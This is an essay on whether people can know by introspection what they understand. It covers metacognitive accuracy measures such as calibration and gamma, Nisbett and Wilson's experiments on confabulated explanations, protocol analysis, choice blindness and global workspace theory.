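# Can people know by introspection what they understand?

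## What does it mean to understand something, and to know it by introspection?

Introspection is how people learn about their own thoughts and feelings without the outward evidence that anyone else would need. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much it can reveal. Psychologists once used it as their main method and now mostly study it as one human ability among others. People commonly assume they can tell by introspection whether they understand something, and they act on what they find. For example, a student may decide not to reread a chapter, or a patient may tell the doctor that the instructions are clear.

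People are sometimes wrong about what they understand. Suppose a reader finishes a chapter on the tides, finds nothing in it difficult, and feels sure of having understood it. An hour later a friend asks why most coasts have two high tides a day when there is only one Moon. The reader can explain that the Moon's gravity raises a bulge of water on the side of the Earth that faces it, but can't explain the bulge on the other side, although two pages of the chapter were about it. In *Self-regulated learning*, Hoffmann (2021) introduces an interview with the educational researcher Anja Prinz by describing a similar experience, and takes it to be familiar to many people.

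The reader may have understood the pages and then forgotten them within the hour, so the failure does not by itself prove a lack of understanding. Letting the reader look at the pages again would help to show which happened. A reader who had only forgotten could then go on without more help, while one who never understood could read aloud the sentence about the far side and still be unable to say why it is true.

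### Understanding as an ability

A reader who says "I understood it" about a text on tides can mean several things. The reader may have understood a sentence, such as "the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side". Anyone who understands that sentence can put it in other words and see what follows from it, for instance that the pull at the Earth's centre is in between. Understanding the whole text takes more, because the reader has to connect sentences that are pages apart and answer questions that no single sentence answers. The reader may also have understood the mechanism the text describes. A person who understands how tides arise can say what would happen if things were different. For example, the tides would weaken if the Moon were farther away, but they would not vanish if there were no Moon, since the Sun raises smaller ones. Finally, the reader may have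 understood a method, such as how to work out the next high tide from the last. People show that they understand a method by applying it to a new case and by noticing when the answer cannot be right.

People often have one of these kinds of understanding without another. Many schoolchildren can do long division without knowing why the procedure works, and a tenant can follow every sentence of a lease without seeing what the clauses together commit them to. So someone who sincerely says "I understand" may understand the sentences but not the mechanism. The reader of the chapter on tides was quite possibly in that position.

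All four involve a grasp of connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates this by contrasting understanding with knowledge. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding cannot be isolated in this way. Even understanding why a coffee cup spilled requires linking the spill to something else, such as a knee that knocked the table.

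In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher of science Petri Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as a lasting ability. He follows Wittgenstein in denying that it is an experience or a process, although coming to understand is a process. The ability consists of knowing what depends on what, which lets a person correctly infer what would happen, or would have happened, if certain things had been otherwise. People can show that they understand a thing by controlling it, predicting what it will do, or explaining it to someone else. Each of these also gives a rough measure of understanding. Other things being equal, a person understands an engine better if they can repair more kinds of failure, or if they can answer a wider variety of questions about why it behaves as it does.

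None of the three abilities is essential to understanding. Nobody can intervene in the past or in the Moon's orbit, so control cannot be the final test. Some people can handle a machine or predict what it will do without being able to put their knowledge into words. Ylikoski allows that they understand it, but adds that scientists must also be able to state the principles they rely on. If the reader of the chapter on tides can't explain what it said, that is strong evidence that they didn't understand its explanation. Being unable to explain how to ride a bicycle would be weaker evidence that someone doesn't know how to ride one.

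One could object that this account describes only the symptoms of understanding, and that understanding itself is presumably some model in the person's head. Ylikoski accepts that a mental model may well cause the ability, but replies that we judge whether the model is correct by what the person can do, never the reverse. That seems to be how teachers and examiners proceed. One remaining worry is that people who have memorised the answers also perform correctly. The best protection, which his measure implies, is to ask many different questions, including some about changed circumstances that the book never mentions. A pupil who has memorised the end-of-chapter answers will do well on those questions but badly on the one about a more distant Moon.

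Here, understanding means grasping how things are connected well enough to explain, infer, apply and carry on correctly. It comes in degrees, and it is always of some aspect of a thing. Ylikoski gives the example of a personal computer. One owner knows the software, another knows the hardware, and most people simply use the machine, but all of them understand something about it.

The feeling of understanding is the conscious sense that something makes sense. Ylikoski calls it the sense of understanding and regards it as a fallible indicator of the ability. Henk de Regt, another philosopher of science, argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The reader closing the book has the feeling without the ability, while most adults reading a road sign have the ability without any particular feeling. The feeling also tends to arrive all at once, whereas the ability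 grows gradually and covers some aspects of the subject before others. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, use the phrase "illusions of understanding" for beliefs that we understand better than we do.

### Introspection and privileged access

Whether people can know by introspection what they understand depends on what counts as introspection, and no simple definition is generally accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) identifies three conditions that few philosophers of mind would reject. Introspection must produce judgments about the mind rather than directly about the outside world, the judgments must be only about one's own mind, and they must concern what is happening in it now or was happening a moment ago. A woman who discovers that she is angry by seeing her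 face in a mirror has not introspected, because she could have learnt the same about anyone else by looking at their face.

Many philosophers set further conditions on what counts as introspection. Some require that the judgment be direct, with no reasoning from outward evidence. Some require that introspection detect an existing state, which would exclude cases where people make something true by saying it to themselves. And some require a special effort of reflection, which would exclude the mind's constant automatic monitoring of itself.

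The restriction to the present makes it hard to explain how people could introspect their understanding. If understanding the tides is an ability, it consists largely in what the reader would say and do if asked, and most of those questions will never be asked. As the reader closes the book, they have in mind a feeling of ease, a few remembered phrases and perhaps a picture of a bulging ocean. They can introspect all of these, but it seems they can only infer the ability from them.

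This argument is not quite conclusive. Beliefs also last and show in what people would say and do, yet philosophers commonly list them among the things that people can introspect. One explanation, called transparency, is that people answer a question about their beliefs by considering the world. If someone asks whether you believe that Stanford is south of Berkeley, you think about the map of California and report what you conclude. People can check their understanding of the tides in a similar way, by silently trying to explain them, and it is a good thing to do. But this method works by exercising the ability, so it is closer to taking a short private test than to looking inward, and it is different from merely consulting the feeling of understanding.

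The private test does show what advantage a person might have over other people. Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to their own mind if they know about it in a different way from other people, and better. A narrower definition, useful for measurement, is that access is privileged when it gives a person information that an observer with the same public evidence lacks. If the reader silently attempts an explanation and gets stuck, the reader has information that the friend across the table lacks.

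Older accounts claimed much more for this privilege. Some philosophers have held that certain judgments about one's own mind are infallible, meaning that they cannot be false, or incorrigible, meaning that nobody else could show them to be false. Descartes counted understanding among the states that a person cannot doubt being in, but he almost certainly did not mean an ability, such as being able to explain why there are two high tides. Claims to have an ability seem neither infallible nor incorrigible, since anybody can show such a claim to be false by asking the right question.

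It is more plausible that introspection gives people special but fallible access to their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, developing an analogy of Crispin Wright's, compares a person's view of their own mind with that of someone whose turn it is to look into a kaleidoscope. The person holding it is the one to ask which colour dominates. That person may still be wrong, because of an afterimage or undiagnosed colour blindness, and people who know how the toy was built may know better than the viewer that the pattern has six-fold rather than eight-fold symmetry. The same applies to someone reading a chapter. Only the reader knows how it felt to read it, but a teacher who has seen two hundred students misunderstand the far-side bulge may well predict the reader's test result better.

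### Process and result

Another limit on introspection is that people can often report the result of their thinking but not the process that produced it. Most people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they found it, they can only say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, take this example from the psychologist George Miller, who used it to distinguish result from process. The result is the thought or judgment a person arrives at, in this case the name. The process is the set of operations that produced it, in this case some search of memory that left no trace the person can report.

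A single example about memory does not establish anything about harder kinds of thinking. Nisbett and Wilson called the step from one to the other a substantial leap, then argued from experiments that it was largely justified. But the distinction between a result and the process that produced it already applies to the reader with the closed book. The reader's judgment "I follow this" is a result. It may have come from checking that each step of the explanation supports the next, or from large print, a friendly style and a familiar topic. If the reader has access only to the result, the two cases can feel exactly alike.

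### Two ways for a self-judgment to be right

The accuracy of such judgments can be measured. Psychologists treat them as part of metacognition, which is judging and steering one's own thinking, learning and memory. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Introspection* describes introspection as the explicit part of the mind's self-monitoring, the part that a person can express. In a typical experiment on reading, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and then take a test on each. The ratings can agree with the test scores in two separate ways.

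One measure is calibration, also known as absolute accuracy, which is how closely the level of people's judgments matches the level of their performance. In *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008) describe a perfectly calibrated person predicting her recall of a list of words. She remembers none of the words she gave a 0 per cent chance, a fifth of those she gave 20 per cent, and so on. Other researchers use a coarser standard and compare only the average judgment with the average score.

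The other is resolution, or relative accuracy. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021) define it in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance* as people's ability to tell, item by item, what they got right from what they got wrong. For texts, it is the ability to tell which chapters one understood better. Resolution depends only on the order of the ratings, not their level.

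The usual measure of resolution is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma coefficient. To compute it, take every possible pair of texts. Let C be the number of pairs that the judgments and the test put in the same order, and D the number that they put in opposite orders. Then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma ranges from −1, when the judgments order every pair of texts incorrectly, to +1, when they order every pair correctly. A value of 0 means the judgments order the texts no better than chance.

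Suppose a reader rates their understanding of four texts as 5, 4, 3 and 2, then scores 60, 80, 70 and 50 on the tests. The reader scored lower on the text rated 5 than on the texts rated 4 and 3, so the ratings and scores disagree for those two pairs. They agree for the other four pairs. So C = 4, D = 2, and gamma is (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33. This is slightly better than usual; *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* reports that readers typically average about 0.25 to 0.27.

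Now let two other people get the same four scores, having predicted them in points.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D | Average | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60 | 80 | 70 | 50 | 65 | |
| First person's predictions | 80 | 100 | 90 | 70 | 85 | 1.00 |
| Second person's predictions | 70 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 65 | −1.00 |

The first person predicts every score 20 points too high, so calibration is poor, but all six pairs of texts are in the right order, so resolution is perfect. This person will stop studying too soon but will know that text D needs the most work. The second person's average prediction equals the average score, but the order is exactly backwards, so any extra study will go to the text that needs it least. The second case also shows why comparing averages is a weak test of calibration, because the individual predictions are off by as much as 30 points and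 the errors cancel out.

Gamma has some awkward properties. Pairs drop out of the count whenever the two judgments are equal or the two results are equal. It also jumps about when there are few texts. Had the reader in the first example scored 75 on the top-rated text and not 60, gamma would have doubled to 0.67. And a person with perfect knowledge of their own chances does not get a gamma of 1. Spellman and colleagues imagine someone who studies 60 words, ten at each of six probabilities of recall from 0 to 100 per cent, and who predicts each probability exactly. She will still recall two of the words she rated at 20 per cent and miss two of those she rated at 80, and such pairs count against her. They give her gamma as .84. (Counting the pairs gives 760 in the same order and 60 in opposite orders, which comes to .85, and more than half of the 1,770 possible pairs play no part.)

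The kind of test can also affect gamma. Psychologists adopted the measure partly because Thomas Nelson argued in 1984 that it does not depend on how well people do on the test. Vuorre and Metcalfe show that this is false for multiple-choice questions. A student who doesn't know the answer, and says so, will still pick the right one of four options about a quarter of the time, and each lucky guess lowers her gamma when it is paired with a wrong answer she felt surer of. Weaker students guess more, so this lowers their gammas more. In six sets of data from multiple-choice mathematics tests, better students appeared to have better resolution. In an experiment comparing formats, this link appeared with multiple choice but not when students had to write their own answers. A finding that people who understand little are also poor judges of what they understand may therefore be partly a result of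 using multiple-choice tests.

Given these distinctions, we can ask whether people have any information about their own understanding that an observer lacks, and whether that information concerns the ability itself or only the feeling that goes with it. A separate question is how much a report of understanding from a student, a colleague or a machine is worth as evidence to somebody else. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, cognitive scientists use such reports as data without taking them at face value. A report used this way can be informative even when it is false. For example, if a teacher knows that a student always predicts a score 20 points too high, the teacher can subtract 20 to get an accurate forecast.

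## Do people observe their thinking or only its results?

A reader who says "I follow this" can usually give a reason, such as that each step led to the next or that the diagram made it clear. The reason is better evidence of understanding if the reader noticed this happening than if they inferred it afterwards. Psychologists have argued since about 1900 about how much of their own thinking people notice.

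### Thoughts without images

In the early 1900s, most experimental psychologists held that conscious thinking consists of sensations and images, including inner speech. At the University of Würzburg, Oswald Külpe and his colleagues gave trained observers small intellectual tasks and asked them immediately afterwards to describe everything that had passed through their minds. Karl Marbe had people lift two weights and judge which was heavier. They judged well but found nothing in consciousness that made the experience a judgment. Henry Watt asked for associations of a fixed kind, such as a wider class that includes dogs, and split each trial into stages so that people could concentrate on one stage at a time. They had little to describe from the stage in which they searched for the answer, and Watt came to think that people settled most of the matter beforehand, when they took in the task.

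In his 1907 experiments on understanding, Karl Bühler read hard questions and aphorisms to experienced psychologists, including Külpe, and asked whether they understood. After they answered yes or no, he wrote down their descriptions of what they had experienced. They had often grasped the point, or knew roughly where an answer lay, without any mental image or words that could have expressed the thought. Bühler concluded that thoughts are a distinct kind of conscious content.

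Edward Titchener, at Cornell, rejected the Würzburg findings. In lectures published in 1909, he argued that the Würzburg observers had reported what their thoughts were about instead of describing the experience of having them. He thought that anyone who described the experience properly would find faint images and bodily sensations. He found many in himself. The idea of meaning, for example, came to him as the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into some dark, soft material. Neither side could settle the dispute, because each could blame the other's observers for bad training and had no public evidence to check their reports against. The stalemate helped to discredit introspection as a method.

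Who was right about the images matters little to whether people observe their thinking, because the observers were describing thoughts they had already had, with or without a picture of a scoop. Watt's observers also had less to describe as they practised a task. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) quotes the psychologist Robert Woodworth's 1938 verdict that "what is imageless is not thought as much as recall". People who simply recall an answer have nothing to report between the question and the answer.

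George Miller made the general claim in 1962 that the result of thinking appears spontaneously in consciousness but the process does not. Five years later Ulric Neisser wrote that the mind constructs what we see from sensory signals, and that only the products of this construction become conscious. He thought the higher mental processes seemed to fit this description too, and in 1975 George Mandler extended it to emotional appraisal, speech production and the control of action. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that none of the three cited data on thinking. They were extrapolating from perception and memory, where the claim is easy to accept. For example, it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging parallel lines to judge a distance.

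The extrapolation from perception to thinking looks doubtful because people talk fluently about why they like someone or why they took a job, even though they have nothing to say about how they see depth. Anyone who thinks people have no access to their thought processes needs to explain where these answers come from and why some of them are surely right.

### The evidence of 1977

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses by applying a causal theory, judging how plausible it is that a particular cause would produce the effect. They may have learnt the theory from their culture or from past experience, or they may improvise one because the cause seems to resemble the effect. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people has probably considered why people enjoy parties in general, and then checked that the guests didn't include people they strongly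 disliked. On this view, a report is correct when the theory happens to fit the case.

Some of the best evidence comes from a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and each time Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the fourth. After several minutes Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, the person tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum, ran to the other cord and waited for the weight to come within reach.

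Maier immediately asked people how they had got the idea. Answers like "It just dawned on me" were common. A psychology professor gave a fuller answer, about swinging across a river and monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of the people mentioned the moving cord. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, before he gave them the useful one. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part, perhaps because a weight on a string looks more like the solution. So even the people who correctly mentioned the moving cord may have just been choosing a plausible cause.

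In other experiments, people overlooked the effect of what the researchers had told them. Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave volunteers a dummy pill before a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, all common reactions to electric shocks. These volunteers accepted four times as much current as those who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks. The researchers explained this by saying that the volunteers had attributed their symptoms to the pill, but only 3 of 12 said they had done so. A typical explanation from the volunteers was that they had got used to shocks by building radios at the age of 13 or 14. When the experimenter described the hypothesis, they tended to find it interesting and to think that many other people would reason that way, but that they themselves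 had not.

Michael Storms and Nisbett obtained a similar result with insomniacs. Those who believed that their dummy pill would arouse them reported falling asleep 28 per cent sooner than before, presumably because they no longer blamed their worries for their racing hearts. Those who expected the pill to relax them reported taking 42 per cent longer. Both groups attributed the change to exams, roommates and girlfriends, and almost all insisted they had forgotten about the pill after swallowing it.

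The experimenters varied what they told people about the pill, so something about those instructions must have made the difference. People did not mention the instructions at all, so their reports left out part of the cause even if the researchers' theory was wrong.

Sometimes people did not notice that their opinions had changed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on busing, the policy of transporting pupils to racially integrate schools. A week or two later they put the students into groups of three who agreed with one another, and added a fourth student whom they had secretly given arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up opposing it. When asked to recall their original opinions, the students were reminded that the experimenters still had their answers and would check. These students still recalled,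 on average, that they had opposed busing from the start, and nobody reported a change of mind.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that all this evidence had weaknesses. Many of the experiments relied on deception, and a solution involving cords and weights may be unusually hard to put into words. In experiments they cited by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present, but persistently denied that the bystanders had influenced them. Few people would want to admit such an influence. So Nisbett and Wilson ran a series of small studies on more ordinary judgments, mostly without deception.

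| What people did | What the researchers varied | Actual effect | What people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 students named the first detergent, and so on, that came to mind | Whether they had memorised related word pairs, such as "ocean–moon" | Target answers, such as "Tide", doubled from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs; about a third agreed when asked directly |
| 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings | Position in the row | They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most | Nobody mentioned position; virtually all denied that it mattered |
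| 60 students estimated how people had behaved in three experiments | Whether they knew what one participant had done | Anything from very large to none | Moderate reliance on the example every time |
| Students rated a teacher's looks, mannerisms and accent | Whether he was warm or cold in an interview | Most found all three attractive if he was warm, irritating if he was cold | They denied it; those who saw the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him |
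| 152 students read a scene by John Updike in which a baby drowns | Whether it included descriptions of the messy crib and of the baby | None on emotional impact | 86% said the crib passage had increased the impact |
| 90 students watched a documentary | A power saw in the hall, or poor focus | None on their ratings | 55% said the noise had lowered a rating; 27% said this of the focus |
| 75 students predicted how much electric shock they would accept | A promise of "no permanent damage" | None on the prediction | A majority said it had made a difference |

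The stocking experiment is the most famous of these. When an interviewer suggested that position might have affected their choice, people usually gave a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or were dealing with a madman. The two psychologists had been trying, without success, to influence people by scenting the clothes, and had not planned to study position.

They said they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and they found that they themselves were no better at predicting the effects than their subjects were at reporting them. They also accepted that some subjects may have been partly right. A student who said he named "Tide" because his mother used it may have needed both that association and the word "ocean" to think of it. People may also have denied that position had an effect because the idea sounded silly. They did not claim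 that people could never report accurately on such processes. Showing that would require interrupting people in the middle of a judgment and coaching them on what to watch for.

### The observer comparison

If people explain their own judgments by applying common theories, a stranger who shares those theories should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a long, fictitious application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the applicant was very attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilt coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Women read the application and rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. They then said how much each factor had influenced each rating.

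Other people, the observers, never saw a file. They answered questions such as how strongly knowing that someone was attractive would influence how much they liked her. The researchers calculated the actual effect of each factor by subtracting the average rating without it from the average rating with it. They then correlated the three sets of numbers.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
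|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were very accurate about intelligence, presumably because our culture is clear about what should count as a sign of it. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of .98. Neither group had much idea what mattered for the other three judgments.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than one from an observer who has just a general description of the situation and the response. Psychologists had been treating any correct report as a sign of awareness. Stockbrokers, for example, can state with some accuracy how much weight they give to a company's earnings when they assess its shares. But they could probably have stated it before seeing any shares, because their teachers told them what weight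 to use. To find out whether a broker is reporting more than this training, one could ask what weight the broker at the next desk uses and see whether that answer predicts the first broker's decisions equally well.

This is a good test of privileged access in the narrow sense, but failing it is weaker evidence against access than it seems. Observers reached .98 on the intelligence ratings, so readers could not have done noticeably better, and those ratings could not have revealed access even if the readers had it. A person who remembered what influenced them would get the same result as one who guessed correctly.

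Another problem is that each of the low correlations rests on only five pairs of numbers, one for each factor. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of .14 from five pairs runs from about −.85 to .91, so the result is compatible with readers knowing nearly everything about what influenced them or getting it nearly all backwards. The close agreement between readers and observers is more convincing, because it appeared for all four judgments.

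In their reply, *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Smith and Miller accused Nisbett and his associates of using inappropriate statistical tests in several of their studies. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found what they considered clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. Averages could hide such access. Suppose the spilt coffee made half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and each reader reported this correctly. The average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed "no effect" would match the average but be wrong about every reader.

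Smith and Miller also complained that the claim was impossible to falsify, because the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report had never been defined. If somebody correctly described a step in their thinking, one could always call that step a result and say that the real process lay behind it. This objection seems right about the distinction between process and result, but it does not apply to the observer comparison, which people can pass or fail. The psychologist Peter White's review of the debate, *Knowing More About What We Can Tell* (1988), has two subjects in its subtitle, introspective access and the accuracy of causal reports. They need to be assessed separately, because a person can give an accurate report thanks to a lucky theory, or have some access and still misjudge what influenced them.

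Another reply, *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), raised the problem of demand characteristics, which are features of an experiment that lead people to guess what answer the experimenter wants. If an experimenter apologises for a noisy power saw and asks whether it affected your ratings, it is natural to say "yes". An observer who hears a description of the same experiment may say "yes" for the same reason. Their agreement would then reflect a shared reading of the question, and would not show that the participant had no better evidence than the observer. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that such pressures might have contributed to people's answers in the studies where the supposed influence had no effect. Demand characteristics explain the stockings study less well, because people there rejected the experimenter's suggestion.

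### Why it feels like observation

If people explain their thinking by applying theories, we need to explain why they feel as if they are observing it directly. Nisbett and Wilson thought this was largely because people do know a great deal about their own minds. They know what they are attending to, what they feel, what they intend and what has happened to them, most of it better than anyone else does. So they easily assume that they can observe their mental processes too.

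People also mistake intermediate results for the process. An acquaintance of the two psychologists claimed to know exactly how he had recalled his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this doesn't explain how he recalled his uncle's surname. Similarly, the professor in Maier's experiment may have imagined monkeys before he thought of the pendulum, and the image may have helped. But the image was also an intermediate result, and he did not report what had produced it or how it led to the solution.

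Another reason is that these explanations are rarely corrected. An insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress to blame. If he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that he was exhausted. Other people can check a claim to understand the tides much more easily.

Private knowledge sometimes lets people explain their own reactions better than an observer can. A man may know that he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back, or that he wasn't listening when someone made the remark that supposedly offended him. Nisbett and Wilson counted this as access to content, not to process, but that classification doesn't affect the comparison with the observer, who lacks the information either way.

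### Reporting thoughts as they come

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head while thinking aloud might say "seven 45s, 315", then "45", then "765". They will not say how they found that seven fives are 35, which most adults retrieve in a single step. According to Ericsson and Simon, this is roughly the level of detail to expect of a good report. On their model, whatever a person attends to enters short-term memory, which holds only a few familiar items at once, perhaps four. The person can then put it into words. Some of it also passes into long-term memory, where they may be able to recover it later. They cannot report anything they never attended to, so if asked about it, they have to infer the answer.

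Practice therefore reduces what people can report. As a task becomes automatic, they do it faster, and the intermediate results no longer enter short-term memory. In a 1935 experiment, people solved a long series of anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same simple way. They came to prefer solutions that fitted the pattern without noticing it. When the scrambling was more complicated, and presumably took more deliberate work to undo, they did notice the pattern. So a novice can sometimes describe steps that an expert no longer can, and being unable to explain how you reached an answer may be a sign of skill.

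When people report what they are attending to, their words agree well with their behaviour. Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell asked people to state a rule before placing each of a series of cards. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. Lucky guesses could explain an earlier experiment that had seemed to show the opposite. Its subjects placed 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a suitable rule only 48.4 per cent of the time, as if they knew more than they could say. Because there were only two piles, somebody who knew the answer on 43.6 per cent of the trials and guessed on the rest would be right by luck on half of the remaining 56.4 per cent, for a total of 71.8 per cent. On that estimate, people knew the answer slightly less often than they stated a suitable rule.

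A report can still leave out information. In a study of how people learn to classify things, subjects wrote down the rule they were using and then sorted a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using their own written rules, and strangers sorted them using the same rules. All the sortings were broadly alike, but the subjects' new ones agreed more closely with the strangers' than with their own originals. The subjects had evidently known something on the first day that their rules left out.

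Ericsson and Simon thought that the 1977 experiments asked for the wrong information. A volunteer asked "Why do you suppose you took more shock than average?" can't find the answer in memory, because they weren't thinking about the other volunteers. Similarly, a reader can't remember how they would have reacted to a story with a passage missing, and can only work it out. In many of the experiments, people could also give a plausible answer without consulting their memory, and had little reason to consult it. A better procedure is to ask people, straight after a single task, for everything they can remember thinking. If they mention a particular subgoal unprompted, that is better evidence that they used it than a "yes" when asked whether they did.

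The model can explain even some of Maier's results. It would predict that people who noticed themselves working towards the pendulum would also remember the moving cord, and everyone who described more than one step did report that hint. Those who failed to report it said the solution came to them in one step. Most experiences of sudden insight may likewise involve steps that people pass through too quickly to report later. But the model less easily explains why everyone who saw the useless hint gave it the credit. They no doubt remembered seeing the weight twirl, but they were wrong about its effect on them.

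People can remember noticing something without knowing what effect it had. To know that the swinging cord helped, they would have to know what would have happened without it, and short-term memory can't contain that. The same is true of events outside the mind. A gardener can watch a plant recover after watering it, but needs other plants, or past experience, to tell whether the water caused the recovery. Smith and Miller similarly objected that the original argument defined causes in a way that denied subjects access to them.

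The two sides otherwise disagree less than their reputations suggest. Ericsson and Simon compared their own list of reportable things with the "private facts" that their opponents accepted people could know: the focus of attention, sensations, emotions, evaluations, plans and intermediate results. The lists matched, except that only Ericsson and Simon's included awareness of ongoing processes. People who report a series of intermediate results have reported the process if "process" means that series, at least down to steps of a second or two, but not if it means whatever turns one result into the next, which neither side thought people could report. By the time Ericsson and Simon (1993) revised their book *Protocol Analysis*, psychologists generally accepted reports of intermediate results as data about thinking in specific tasks.

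Later researchers have also identified reportable steps outside problem-solving. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can introspect on several stages of even an elementary decision before the final one. They can also report that they are rehearsing something in memory.

### Swapped photographs

People who explain a choice afterwards are more prone to error than people who think aloud during the task. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this kind of error in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. Then they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected one instead. People noticed the swap on no more than about a quarter of these trials. On the rest, they usually explained a choice they had not made,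 and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

Psychologists call this sort of explanation a confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did or thought something. Some patients with surgically separated brain hemispheres confabulate similarly. The explanation about the earrings must be false, since the chosen face had none, but it sounded no different from explanations of real choices. A fluent, confident reason is therefore poor evidence that the speaker remembers choosing for that reason. This does not show that people never remember their reasons, because someone who picks between two strangers' faces in a few seconds, with nothing at stake, may not have had any worth remembering.

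Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 but added an interview after some of the choices. Before the photograph appeared, a skilled interviewer helped the person relive the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. With this help, people detected the swap in about 80 per cent of cases. They clearly had more information about their choices than they normally used, but it is less clear that this information was about the process of choosing. Someone who has spent several minutes recalling a face is more likely to notice that they are now looking at a different one, even if they have no idea why they preferred the first.

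### Knowing the weights behind one's choices

Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people about more deliberate choices. People chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute and what general method they had used. The researchers fitted computational models to each person's choices to estimate the weights and method. They could then compare each person's report with that person's behaviour, which avoids the problem with averages in the study of the job applicant.

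The average correlation between reported and estimated weights ranged from .57 to .86 across the studies. Between a third and a half of participants described their method entirely correctly, two to three times as many as would have by chance. When the researchers asked decision scientists to predict the results, the scientists expected people to know considerably less about their own weights, apparently because they had drawn too strong a conclusion from the stockings study.

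People could report their own weights better than chance without doing better than an observer would. If nearly everybody cares more about the rent than about the colour of the front door, a stranger could guess my weights and get a good correlation too. To exclude this, we need to know whether people who say they care unusually much about an attribute really do give it more weight than other people do. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, made this kind of comparison. Across seven attributes of schools, the correlations between parents' importance ratings and the weights estimated from their choices ranged from .11 to .64, with an average of .39. Using the stated weights instead of the estimated ones would have changed about 16 per cent of the decisions.

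The researchers took this as a sign that the parents' self-knowledge was limited, and it is discouraging for someone advising parents. It is rather more favourable as evidence about introspection, because parents who rated an attribute higher also tended to give it more weight. A theory that all parents share cannot explain that difference between them, so they must have known something about themselves in particular. Even two different methods of measuring such weights typically correlate at only .40 to .70, so .39 is not far below what one could hope for. Still, parents could have learnt their priorities from their past choices, or from hearing themselves argue about schools, as a spouse might learn them. The correlation does not show whether they noticed the weighing as they did it.

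How far Miller's claim is right depends on what we mean by the process of thinking. People can report many of the thoughts that lead them to an answer, if they attended to them and someone asks soon enough. They do not seem to observe what turns one thought into the next, and they have to infer what influenced them, though they sometimes infer it well. If a reader of the chapter on tides gets stuck while trying to explain the bulge on the far side, they can notice exactly where, and their report is as good as any that people give while thinking aloud. But they cannot observe in the same way whether the argument or the friendly style made the chapter seem clear. If they say it was the argument, their answer may be no better than a guess by someone who has only glanced at the book.

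## Why is only part of thinking conscious?

As people read, they recognise letters, retrieve the meanings of words, work out what "it" refers to and connect each sentence with earlier ones. They are conscious of very little of this. Someone reading about the tides may notice only a thought about the Moon and a vague sense that the reading is going well. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have offered different explanations of why the rest stays unconscious. Several of these could be true at once, but each implies something different about how well people can know what they understand.

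### Many processes and one broadcast

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, in which the brain unconsciously runs many specialised processes at once, such as recognising a face or finding the meaning of a word. Their results compete for a place in a global workspace, which holds very little, and only for a few seconds. The winning result becomes available to all the other processes, so the person can remember it, talk about it and plan with it. According to Baars, this broadcast makes the result conscious. That would explain how a brain that does many things in parallel can produce a single, narrow stream of thought.

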